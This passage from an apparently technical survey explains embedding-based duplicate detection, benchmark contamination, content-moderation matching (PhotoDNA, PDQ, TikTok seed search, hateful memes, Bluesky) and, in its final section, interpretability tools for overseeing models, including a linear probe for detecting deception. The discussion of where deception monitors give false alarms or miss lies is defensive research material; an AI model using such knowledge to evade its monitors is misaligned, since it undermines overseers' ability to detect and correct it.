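Embeddings can also remove too much. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?*, built a collection of prompts for testing whether language models respect safety, values and culture. They compared embeddings with *SimHash*, which gives similar texts short codes that differ in few bits:

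| Result | SimHash | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts discarded | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Near-duplicates left behind | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Over-pruning of prompts with distinct meanings | 5.6% | 14.8% |
| Loss from rare subject areas | 3.9% | 11.6% |

The embeddings left more near-duplicates than SimHash did, and raising the threshold would leave even more. The comparison may depend on what counts as a near-duplicate, since a definition based on wording would favour SimHash. Losing examples from rare subject areas matters for a safety test, because the test can't reveal failures on subjects it no longer covers.

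Li, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to label pairs of web pages as duplicates or not, choosing pairs whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.90. Even among pairs with a similarity between 0.99 and 1.00, it labeled 37.5% as not duplicates, so any threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would have produced many false matches. Specialist pages are particularly prone to false matches because they share so much terminology.

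They therefore replaced the fixed threshold with a vote. Every match adds points to a page, and the program removes the page only when its total passes a target of 10:

| Similarity of the match | Points | False matches with a single match | False matches with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
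| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

A page with one match at 0.995 gets 8 points and is kept, while a page with matches at 0.985 and 0.945 gets 11 and is removed. Voting lowered the false-match rate in every band, but more than a fifth of the matches were still false. Voting may also remove the specialist pages it was meant to protect. Six matches at 0.91 add up to 12 points, and a medical page could easily have six such matches with other pages that use the same terms.

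Despite these errors, models did better when their training data had gone through this step. Losing some distinct pages can be worthwhile if the step also removes many redundant ones. The percentages measure disagreement with GPT-4o, which may not judge duplicates exactly as people would.

### How one wrong match spreads

The methods so far compare two items at a time, but a program that removes duplicates usually has to form groups. If it matches A with B and B with C, it puts all three in one group, even if it never compared A with C or would have judged them different. One wrong match between two groups of five therefore creates 25 false pairs.

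Liu and colleagues give an example with four records, each a photograph with a caption:

| Record | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | People playing frisbee | Describes the frisbee game |
| A2 | The same frisbee photograph | Describes a giraffe and a zebra, by mistake |
| B1 | The giraffe | The same caption as A2 |
| B2 | The same giraffe photograph | Differs from A2's caption by one word |

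The test had labels for only two of the pairs: B1 and B2 match, and A2 and B1 do not. A classifier got both right. It also matched A1 with A2, which share a photograph, and A2 with B2, which have nearly the same caption. The second match is wrong, but the test did not count it as an error because that pair had no label. The chain A1–A2–B2–B1 then put all four records in one group. If the program kept only the record whose caption best fitted its photograph, it would keep A1 and delete both records of the giraffe.

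On the full test, where each record's source photograph or product determined the labels, the same classifier accepted no false matches among 9,494 labelled pairs. But there were 18 million possible pairs, and after the program formed groups, 7,711,852 of them (about 43%) were pairs of records that showed different things but were in the same group. The largest group, which included records from outside the test set, had 33,362 members. A classifier can therefore accept no false matches in a test on labelled pairs and still produce groups that are almost useless.

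Liu and colleagues limited each group to at most five records. Their program accepts matches in order of confidence and skips any that would create a larger group. This cut the false pairs from 7,711,852 to 385. Deleting individual wrong matches would not have helped much, because several chains connected most of the false pairs.

The limit restricts how far errors spread but does not correct them. It would not separate the four records in the example, since four is below the limit. The limit also has to suit the data. When Liu and colleagues added things with 10 to 40 records each, a limit of 64 gave an F1 score of 0.998, but a limit of five broke up genuine groups and lowered the score to 0.30.

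Deleting duplicates can lose information even when the records are grouped correctly. In one group, a program that kept a single record would have kept the caption "A cat sleeping on a bed with a small TV in a bedroom" and deleted one that mentioned the cat's long hair and the white bed. Liu and colleagues had two AI models check 187 such deletions from 50 groups. Both models found a lost fact in 70 deletions, and at least one model did in 141.

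Their own method is meant to keep captions that add facts. It deleted only 28 records from the same groups, and 5 to 15 of those deletions lost a fact. Choosing 28 of the 187 deletions at random would have lost a fact in about 10 to 21 cases, so most of the improvement came from deleting fewer records and a smaller part from choosing better which ones to delete.

### Test questions in other words

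Missing a duplicate matters most when it matches a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items with the same content or solution as a test question but a different wording or form. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

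One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that did the same thing. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the one in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The two functions share little text, but a programmer would see that they solve the same problem.

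Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of test questions. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training, then took the items closest to each test question. A language model judged whether each item was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it accepted. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of programming competition problems.

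They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, and each question had 100 candidates. Even a 1% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of questions with no real duplicates (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The second judge should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result is also fairly reliable, since about 40% of its close candidates were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure could be too high or too low.

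Standard decontamination removed very few of the duplicates. The most effective single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, searched for shared 50-character strings and caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Developers still rely on similar filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing a training document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for matching 8-token runs and states that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

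Embeddings find more of these duplicates, but cosine similarity alone does not identify them reliably. Only 60% to 85% of the candidates that Spiesberger and colleagues sampled with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. The share can be far lower in mathematics. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) checked 16 collections of training problems against six benchmarks. Of 59 sampled problems that a threshold of 0.80 would have removed, 52 were distinct from every test question they had matched.

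Xin also compared several removal rules on collections that had played no part in setting them up:

| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real matches | Real matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 100% | 7% |
| Exact text or word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| Also cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Also cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Matching checked by a language model | 98% | 98% |

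The last column counts only matches among the candidates the search had already found, so the true shares are probably lower. Still, having a language model read both problems worked much better than any threshold. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar check for a cybersecurity model. Security texts tend to have similar embeddings by default, according to the report, so the developers raised their threshold to 0.8 and had a language model examine some of the matches.

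Xin also disagrees with Spiesberger and colleagues about what counts as the same question. Suppose a test question is to find the speed of a train that covers 60 miles in two hours, and a training problem is to find the speed of a different train that covers 90 miles in three hours, with a delay. Xin treats problems as distinct if they share a template but have different numbers and a different answer. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the training problem could be a duplicate, because learning to solve it may be enough to solve the test question. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results, along with the different subjects and embedding models.

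### What training on duplicates does to scores

To find out whether semantic duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They wrote the semantic duplicates for this experiment with the help of language models. The table shows accuracy on the other half, whose questions the added training data did not duplicate. The last row instead uses training items that were close to the benchmark's questions in embedding space but were not duplicates:

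| Added training data | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.4% to 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Close non-duplicates | 65.3% to 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did. They did not help on ZebraLogic, and the gain on MBPP was not large compared with its margin of error.

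Close non-duplicates brought no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks, which suggests that a similar topic is not enough to improve results. MuSR is weak evidence for this, because the closest items in the training data had a similarity of only about 0.4. MBPP is a better test, because its close candidates really were similar to the test items.

In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR benchmark's questions, with four duplicates per question. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, and the searched data contained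 no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what such a rate could do, but it does not show that duplicates affected Olmo 3's actual MuSR score.

### Whether test scores can be trusted

These results cast doubt on a common check for contamination, which compares a model's accuracy on questions it has seen with its accuracy on questions it has not. After training on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, Olmo 3 did equally well on both halves, but its accuracy stayed flat on True Detective, a different benchmark of reasoning about stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Someone who compared only the two halves of MuSR would have mistaken this gain for a general improvement in reasoning.

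Their evidence for the second half of that claim is limited. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective before and after the training, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. But training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Some of what looks like contamination may be ordinary learning, and the results do not show that the abilities of current models are an illusion.

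*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compared training on data with and without standard decontamination and found no consistent difference in the results. The copied test questions may have had little effect, or the filter, which matched n-grams, may have left reworded questions in both versions of the training data.

Contamination can make a model seem more capable than it is on new problems, and on a safety test it can make the model seem safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose the training data includes reworded versions of a safety test's harmful requests, paired with refusals. The model might refuse 95% of the test's requests but only 70% of new ones that ask for similar help in another setting. None of the benchmarks in these studies measures safety, but nothing about the mechanism limits it to programming or logic.

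How much each of the two errors matters also depends on the task. In Xin's collections, the threshold of 0.80 would have removed 0.96% of the training problems, compared with 0.08% for the rule that used a language model. Most of the extra removals would probably have been mistakes, but a developer who mainly wants a trustworthy test could accept losing about 1% of the data. At the same error rate, ordinary deduplication would discard much more data by mistake, because it can remove a third of a collection or more.

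Better filters can't help with a model whose training data is secret. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report each benchmark score alongside a score on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model does well above chance. If only the first score rises, the improvement may be shallow. They also recommend benchmarks that keep adding new questions, since training data collected earlier is less likely to contain duplicates of them.

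## Finding variants of known harmful content

A platform that has found one harmful item usually wants to find others like it. The methods are much the same as for removing duplicates, but "like it" can mean several things. Suppose moderators take down a video of a dangerous stunt. They may then want to find:

- copies of the same video
- edited versions of it, for instance with a new caption
- new videos that are harmful for the same reason, such as another person trying the stunt somewhere else

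Copies and edited versions share footage with the original, so a measure of visual similarity can find many of them. But it may miss a new video of the stunt that shares no footage with the original, and it may match a news report that uses much of that footage to warn people. The platform's policy determines which of these to remove, and a general-purpose embedding model isn't trained on that policy.

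### Lists of known images

Many platforms look for copies with PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed and donated to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse. PhotoDNA turns an image into a perceptual hash and compares it with a list of hashes of images that people have already identified as illegal. Microsoft says PhotoDNA is meant to find copies of the same image and cannot identify a person or an object.

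Ordinary hashes, such as MD5, match only identical files. Resizing an image or saving it in another format gives it a new hash, even if it looks the same to a viewer, according to the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC). Microsoft explains that PhotoDNA tolerates small changes because it converts the image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. Microsoft uses both kinds of hash on its consumer services, according to its page *How we use Technology to detect harmful content*.

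ICMEC puts the likelihood of a false match with PhotoDNA at 1 in 10 billion, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to each image or to each comparison between two hashes. If a platform checks a billion images a day against a list of a million hashes, it should expect one false match every ten days if the rate is per image, or 100,000 a day if it is per comparison.

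Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, describe a similar tool called PDQ, which detects identical and nearly identical photos. Facebook released it for anyone to use. When Facebook removes terrorist propaganda, it shares the hashes with other companies, which can then find the same images on their own services without receiving the originals. Davis and Rosen also mention research with four universities on finding images that people have altered to avoid detection.

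Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook diagram that arranges matching methods by how deeply they analyse an image. MD5 is at the shallow end, and machine learning, labelled "semantic", is at the deep end. PhotoDNA and PDQ are nearer the shallow end, under "syntactic". Deeper methods find more matches but need more computing power and match less strictly.

Hash lists therefore work best for copies and light edits. They miss many heavier edits, as in the test by Liu and colleagues, where a perceptual hashing tool missed more than half of the edited pairs. A new image is not on any list, and there is no reason to expect its hash to resemble that of another image that breaks the same rule. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* states that the cloud version is only for images of child exploitation and suggests that a different service may be better for other purposes.

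### Searching from seed videos

A classifier can recognise new items, but it needs many labelled examples, which are hard to collect when a harmful trend has only just appeared. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, describe how TikTok searches for such trends using a few examples:

1. Moderators or an algorithm choose *seed videos* that represent the trend. The algorithm can pick them from dense clusters of similar videos, or keep seeds whose earlier matches were mostly right.
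2. A network turns the seeds and all newly published videos into embeddings.
3. The system computes the cosine similarity between each new video and each seed.
4. It compares these scores with several similarity thresholds. Depending on which threshold a video passes, the system may send it to a moderator or restrict it.
5. The system keeps track of how many of its top results are right and adjusts the seeds and thresholds.

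In the company's tests, a video's score was its highest similarity to any seed. A video with similarities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.92 to three seeds would score 0.92. One badly chosen seed can therefore cause many false matches, even if the others are well chosen. Liang and colleagues consider the choice of seeds the most critical part of the system.

They also changed what the embeddings treat as similar. In the contrastive training described earlier, the only positive pair for a video would be two altered copies of it. Liang and colleagues also count two videos as a positive pair if moderators gave them the same harm label. The loss is

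L = Σᵢ (−1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ/τ) ]

where P(i) is the set of videos that form a positive pair with video i, p runs over that set, and a runs over every video in the batch except i. The embeddings z and the temperature τ are as before.

Suppose the batch contains a stunt video, an altered copy of it, a different-looking video of the same stunt and a similar-looking but harmless video of gymnastics. With τ at 0.1, the loss for the stunt video might change as follows:

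| Similarity to the stunt video | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Different-looking video of the same stunt | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Harmless gymnastics video | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss with only the copy as a positive pair | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss with harm labels | 3.32 | 0.82 |

Training favors the second arrangement only when it uses labels, which make that arrangement's loss much lower. Without labels, the loss is the same in both columns.

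Liang and colleagues trained four networks on the same collection of TikTok videos and tested them on four moderation tasks. The table shows how many of the top 200 results were right:

| Training method | Uses harm labels | Correct results among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 9% to 56% |
| MoCo, a contrastive method | No | 65% to 82% |
| ResNet-50, trained as a classifier | Yes | 68% to 87% |
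| Contrastive training with harm labels | Yes | 69% to 89% |

The gap between CLIP and the last method is large, but harm labels explain only part of it. MoCo, which also had no labels, scored 4 to 12 points below the best method on every task. Using the labels for contrastive learning instead of training a classifier added only 1 to 4 points. The labels do seem to help, but comparing with CLIP exaggerates their importance.

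In another test, the researchers used 25 trends that neither the search system nor TikTok's classifier had encountered in training. They gave the search system 5% of each trend's videos as seed examples. Its F1 score was 0.87 with pictures alone and 0.95 with text added, compared with 0.40 for the classifier. The classifier received no examples of the new trends, so the comparison mainly shows how useful a few examples are. The search system still has a practical advantage, because the company could use it to respond to a trend within a day instead of the usual five.

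The researchers checked three trends on the live platform by hand. The search system found 96% to 100% of the videos in each trend, while the classifier found 1% to 2%. After the company added the search system, total moderation actions rose by 10.3%.

All of these results come from TikTok employees who tested their own system on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. A rise in moderation actions does not show that the extra actions were correct. Trends are probably an easy case. Liang and colleagues observe that trending videos often form dense clusters, so a new video in a trend tends to resemble the seeds. A video that causes the same harm in an unfamiliar way may not be near any seed.

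### What lies near harmful posts

Independent researchers can study Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to look for harmful posts that Bluesky had missed.

They started with 336 posts, each with one image and a label that Bluesky usually applies automatically, such as "porn", "self-harm" or "graphic-media". For each one, they found the unlabeled post with the most similar embedding among 40 million random posts. They used a general-purpose embedding model that handles both text and images.

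They then ran the retrieved posts through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automatic system, in which a commercial classifier scores each image on about a hundred visual categories and published rules turn some of those scores into labels. The reconstruction flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts, so it was a good approximation. It flagged 47 of the 336 retrieved posts. Two people examined the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe.

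Even the closest match to a harmful post was therefore usually harmless. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a general embedding combines all of a post's topical and visual features, and harm is only one of them. A photograph of a person in a swimming pool might be close to a pornographic one because the two share a similar pose, lighting and water.

The 36 unsafe posts make up 10.7% of the 336. Nobody judged the 47 flagged posts by hand, so the true share could be from 10.7% to 24.7%. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, people found 27 unsafe ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, so about 2% of the unlabelled posts were unsafe. Searching near known harmful posts therefore seems to find unsafe ones at least five times as often as searching at random, though the comparison is rough because the random sample also included posts without images. The method works well for choosing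 posts for people to check, but poorly for deciding which posts to remove.

The researchers took the nearest post regardless of how similar it was. A similarity threshold might have raised the share of results that were unsafe, but it would also have missed some unsafe posts.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a second study by an overlapping team, collected 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones. People judged most of them safe, but the share judged unsafe, 34.6%, was much higher than in the first study. The second sample covered more kinds of harm, including rudeness and threats, and the researchers did not first set aside posts that the automatic rules would have flagged. Both differences could have raised the share.

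Singh and colleagues also looked at why the automatic rules missed the 36 unsafe posts. In 22 cases, the classifier scored a relevant category fairly high, but below the rule's threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores only to categories that none of the rules used. Lowering the thresholds would catch some of the 22 but would probably flag more harmless posts.

Harmless posts can also look harmful. One group of posts labeled "self-harm" contained a well-known 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had posted it to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. The classifier also mislabeled body art and film stills. In each case it had responded to something that was really in the picture, but the reason for posting the picture was different.

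People also need context to judge a post. The annotators agreed with Bluesky's labels on 91% of posts that started a conversation but only 72% of replies, which they had to judge without the rest of the thread. For the label "rude", they agreed only 51% of the time. Some of the disagreement between an embedding and a person may therefore come from differences in the information each had.

### Memes that one change makes harmless

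Memes give a clearer test, because researchers can keep most of an item the same and change only what makes it hateful. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The meme is mean, though neither part is mean by itself. Replacing the skunk with roses makes it harmless, as does changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell".

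Kiela and colleagues call these harmless versions *benign confounders*. To make one, they replace as little as they can of a hateful meme's picture or caption to make the meme harmless. Their collection has 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% are hateful only because of how the picture and caption combine, another 40% are benign confounders, 10% are hateful because of the picture or caption alone, and 10% are ordinary harmless memes.

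The confounders make it hard for a model to succeed by relying on a shortcut, such as a particular word. Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50%. A text-only model scored 63%, picture-only models scored about 53%, and the best model that used both scored 69%. Trained people scored 85%.

A simple embedding shows why similarity works badly here. Suppose a program makes one vector for the caption and another for the picture, both of length 1, and joins them end to end. The cosine similarity of two memes is then the average of the similarity of their captions and that of their pictures:

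| Compared with a hateful meme | Caption | Picture | Whole meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version with a new picture | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Another hateful meme | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

A search for similar memes would return the harmless version first, and no similarity threshold could correct that order.

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, found the same problem in HateCLIPper, a hate detector built on CLIP. They show three hateful memes, each with two harmless versions. The hateful memes' similarities to their harmless versions ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and the detector classified all three hateful memes as harmless.

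Their remedy is to search for the most confusing pairs during training:

1. HateCLIPper turns each meme into an embedding, and a small extra network adjusts it. Only the extra network changes during training.
2. For each meme, the program finds the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label. For a hateful meme, the latter is often its own harmless version.
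3. The program adjusts the extra network to bring the first pair closer together and push the second pair apart. It also pushes the meme away from others in the batch that have the opposite label.
4. After each pass through the data, it computes the embeddings again, so the next search finds the pairs that are most confusing at that point.

The system is trained with the contrastive loss given earlier, with a temperature of 1. A meme's match is the similar meme with the same label, and its rivals are the memes with the opposite label. If a meme has a similarity of 0.6 to its match and 0.9 to a single rival, this loss is about 0.85. Changing the similarities to 0.9 and −0.8 lowers it to about 0.17. A second loss trains the system to classify memes as hateful or harmless.

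After this training, the similarities between the three hateful memes and their harmless versions fell to between −0.57 and −1.00, and the detector classified all nine memes correctly. Mei and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they may not be typical. On 24 memes that had such confusing versions, the number classified correctly rose from 16 (66.7%) to 20 (83.3%). This is weak evidence, because even if the method corrected four mistakes and introduced none, a result that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in eight. On the full test, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.8%, but only to 77.1% when the researchers left out the most similar memes with the opposite label.

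Mei and colleagues hoped that their system could deal with new kinds of hateful meme without retraining. It can classify a meme by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more, so a platform can update it by adding examples. To test this, they trained the system on memes about COVID-19 and then used it on the collection of Kiela and colleagues:

| Memes used in training | Memes used as labelled neighbours | Accuracy |
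|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 | 57.2% |
| COVID-19 | Kiela and colleagues | 59.9% |
| Kiela and colleagues | Kiela and colleagues | 78.3% |

Adding relevant examples improved results by less than three points, while training on them added another 18. The embedding had learned which differences mattered for one kind of harm, and most of this did not carry over to another kind. TikTok's system did better with new trends, perhaps because it had learned from 230 million labelled videos and because videos in a trend resemble one another.

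The detectors in these tests are several years old, and stronger models may judge the same memes more accurately. But a platform that uses fixed embeddings to choose what a stronger model examines can still miss a hateful meme whose embedding is far from those of all known examples.

### Reading the text in an image

Sometimes the deciding context is written in the image itself. In *PIXELMOD*, Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024) studied pictures posted on Twitter about the 2020 US presidential election. One had the words "Fraud. The Biggest Disgrace In Our History". A search for similar pictures also returned one that looked much the same but made no claim of fraud and instead reported that Fox News had projected a win for Joe Biden.

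The PixelMod system first finds images that look similar and then compares the text in them. It uses PDQ, which gives each image a 256-bit code. PDQ's developers suggest treating two images as a match if at most 32 bits differ, but PixelMod allows up to 90. If codes were evenly spread, those of unrelated images would differ by 128 bits on average. Even then, with a limit of 90, each search of an index of 19.7 million images, about the size of PixelMod's, would return a few dozen unrelated images by chance. The codes of real images are not evenly spread, so the number could be much higher.

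This loose limit is workable because PixelMod also compares the text in the two images. Software reads the words in both images and breaks them into overlapping runs of four characters or words. PixelMod keeps the match if the overlap between the two sets of runs, measured the same way as for MinHash, is at least 0.05. PixelMod skips this check if the original image contains no text.

Paudel and colleagues tested the system on 50 images. They searched for similar ones with two perceptual hashes, then checked all 11,825 results by hand and found that 9,785 matched in both appearance and text:

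| Method | Retrieved images that were real matches | Real matches found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 embeddings | 44.0% | 96.2% |
| CLIP embeddings of the picture and its text | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| PDQ, up to 32 bits | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| PixelMod | 99.0% | 97.9% |

The ResNet embeddings retrieved other pictures of the same politicians, which explains their many false matches. Combining the picture and text in one CLIP embedding worked better but was less accurate than checking them separately. A small difference in wording may barely change a combined embedding, but a separate text check can reject the match.

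The comparison favours PixelMod in two ways. The researchers chose its settings using the same 50 images they then used to compare it with the other methods. They also used two perceptual hashes to find the candidates, so no method was penalised for missing an edited version that both hashes had missed. The true share of matches found is probably lower than 97.9%.

They then searched for variants of 959 images that had appeared in tweets with warning labels. The hash found 50,439 similar images, and the text check reduced these to 40,244. Twitter had put warnings on only 2,950 of the tweets containing them. Some of the rest may have been fact-checks that reproduced a false image, including its text, to explain what was wrong with it. PixelMod could not distinguish these from tweets that spread the image as true, because it compares only the images themselves.

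Paudel and colleagues checked the labelled images by hand before using them as PixelMod's starting images, or seeds, and discarded those that did not themselves make a false claim about the election. Many people attach a generic cartoon to a tweet that makes a false claim. If such cartoons had been kept as seeds, PixelMod would have flagged every unrelated tweet that used them.

### Giving models similar cases

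A vision-language model can judge a post directly, so the decision doesn't rely on a similarity score. Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways of telling such models what Bluesky prohibits. They gave the models either the written policy or examples of posts that Bluesky had labelled, along with ten safe posts.

They chose the labelled examples in three ways, with ten for each label. One set was random. The *prototypical* set contained the posts closest to the average embedding for a label, and the *contextual* set contained the labelled posts most similar to the post the model was judging.

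The contextual examples led to much worse results than the prototypical ones, even though a person deciding a hard case would probably want to know about similar ones. The models flagged too many posts, often as rude. A likely reason is that every similar example was a post Bluesky had labelled, while the safe examples came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and the researchers did not select them for similarity. A model judging a harmless joke would therefore get many similar posts that were all harmful. Adding similar safe posts might help for the same reason that harmless versions of memes helped Mei and colleagues, but the study did not test this.

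Even prototypical examples made some models flag more. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe:

| Model and guidance | Flagged posts that were unsafe | Unsafe posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, written policy | 55% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5, prototypical examples | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6, written policy | 31% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6, prototypical examples | 27% | 88% |
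| Gemma 4, written policy | 42% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, prototypical examples | 31% | 92% |

With the examples, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 found many more unsafe posts but also raised more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if people check the flagged posts. But the sample has so few unsafe posts that one post changes the last column by about four points.

With the written policy, the models did much better on the posts that closely resembled labelled ones. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the unsafe posts among them, and 80% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, compared with only 34.6% of the raw search results. As with duplicate test questions, embeddings were useful for finding candidates, but a model that read each candidate was better at judging it.

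Processing speed limits how widely a platform can do this. Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples, because each example can include images. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At 49 a minute, judging all of them would take about 50 copies of their set-up running continuously. Selecting posts with embeddings would reduce the number of copies needed, but the model would never judge the harmful posts that this selection missed.

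A model's accuracy also depends on the policy it applies. Llama Guard, a model specialised in detecting unsafe content, flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations when it followed its own list of harms, although people judged none of them unsafe. It flagged 4% when it followed Bluesky's policy.

### When the embedding model changes

Seeds, thresholds and classifiers depend on a particular embedding model, and companies regularly replace their models. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated how such a change could affect a safety classifier. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the comments' embeddings, then changed the embeddings of the test comments without retraining it.

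At first, the classifier gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one about 85% to 90% of the time. After a small simulated change, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 80%. A company that monitored only confidence could easily overlook the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the change that caused this as a shift of about one degree in an embedding's direction, but their formula for random noise implies a shift of about 31 degrees. The formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. The classifier may be considerably less fragile than the headline result suggests.

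The researchers also used artificial noise and rotations instead of real updates, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. But the problem does not depend on their simulation. Two models can make the same predictions with quite different embeddings, as the recommender models did, so a new version will not necessarily keep the old coordinates.

The same problem affects a search from seeds. Suppose the old model gave a seed video the embedding (1, 0), and the updated model gives an exact copy the embedding (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the system misses the copy. Re-embedding the seed with the updated model brings the similarity back to 1. The company may still need new thresholds, because an update can also change how close the embeddings of different videos are. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers with every update and testing them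 on newly labelled examples.

Recomputing the embeddings requires the original videos, which a company may have deleted or may not be allowed to keep. Hash lists work without the originals, because an old hash still matches new copies of an image as long as the hashing algorithm stays the same.

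## Oversight that relies on human concepts

A moderator who receives a false match can look at the video and reject it, but an overseer who interprets a model's internal activity as "deception" or "striped belly" often has only that label to go on. The label is useful if the model groups cases as people do, so that activity labeled "deception" appears in the cases people would call deception and in few others. If the activity also appears whenever the model writes fiction, the overseer gets false alarms, and if it is absent for some kinds of lie, the overseer misses those lies.

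### Three ways to find a concept in a model

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts its answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into concept scores and f turns the scores into an answer. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Suppose f adds one point for bone spurs and two for a narrowed joint, and the model reports both. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade falls from 3 to 2.

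The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 concepts such as wing colour, named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled concepts. It rewrites an embedding x as a list z in which most entries are zero, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

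z = σ(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b

σ turns low values into zeros, and training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to keep x̂ close to x while using few active entries. Each entry is a *unit*, and researchers usually name it after what the inputs that activate it have in common. For example, they might call a unit "striped belly" if it is active mainly for photographs of birds with striped bellies.

A *linear probe* starts from labelled examples of a concept. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes one of the simplest kinds:

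w = μ(deceptive) − μ(truthful), score = w · h

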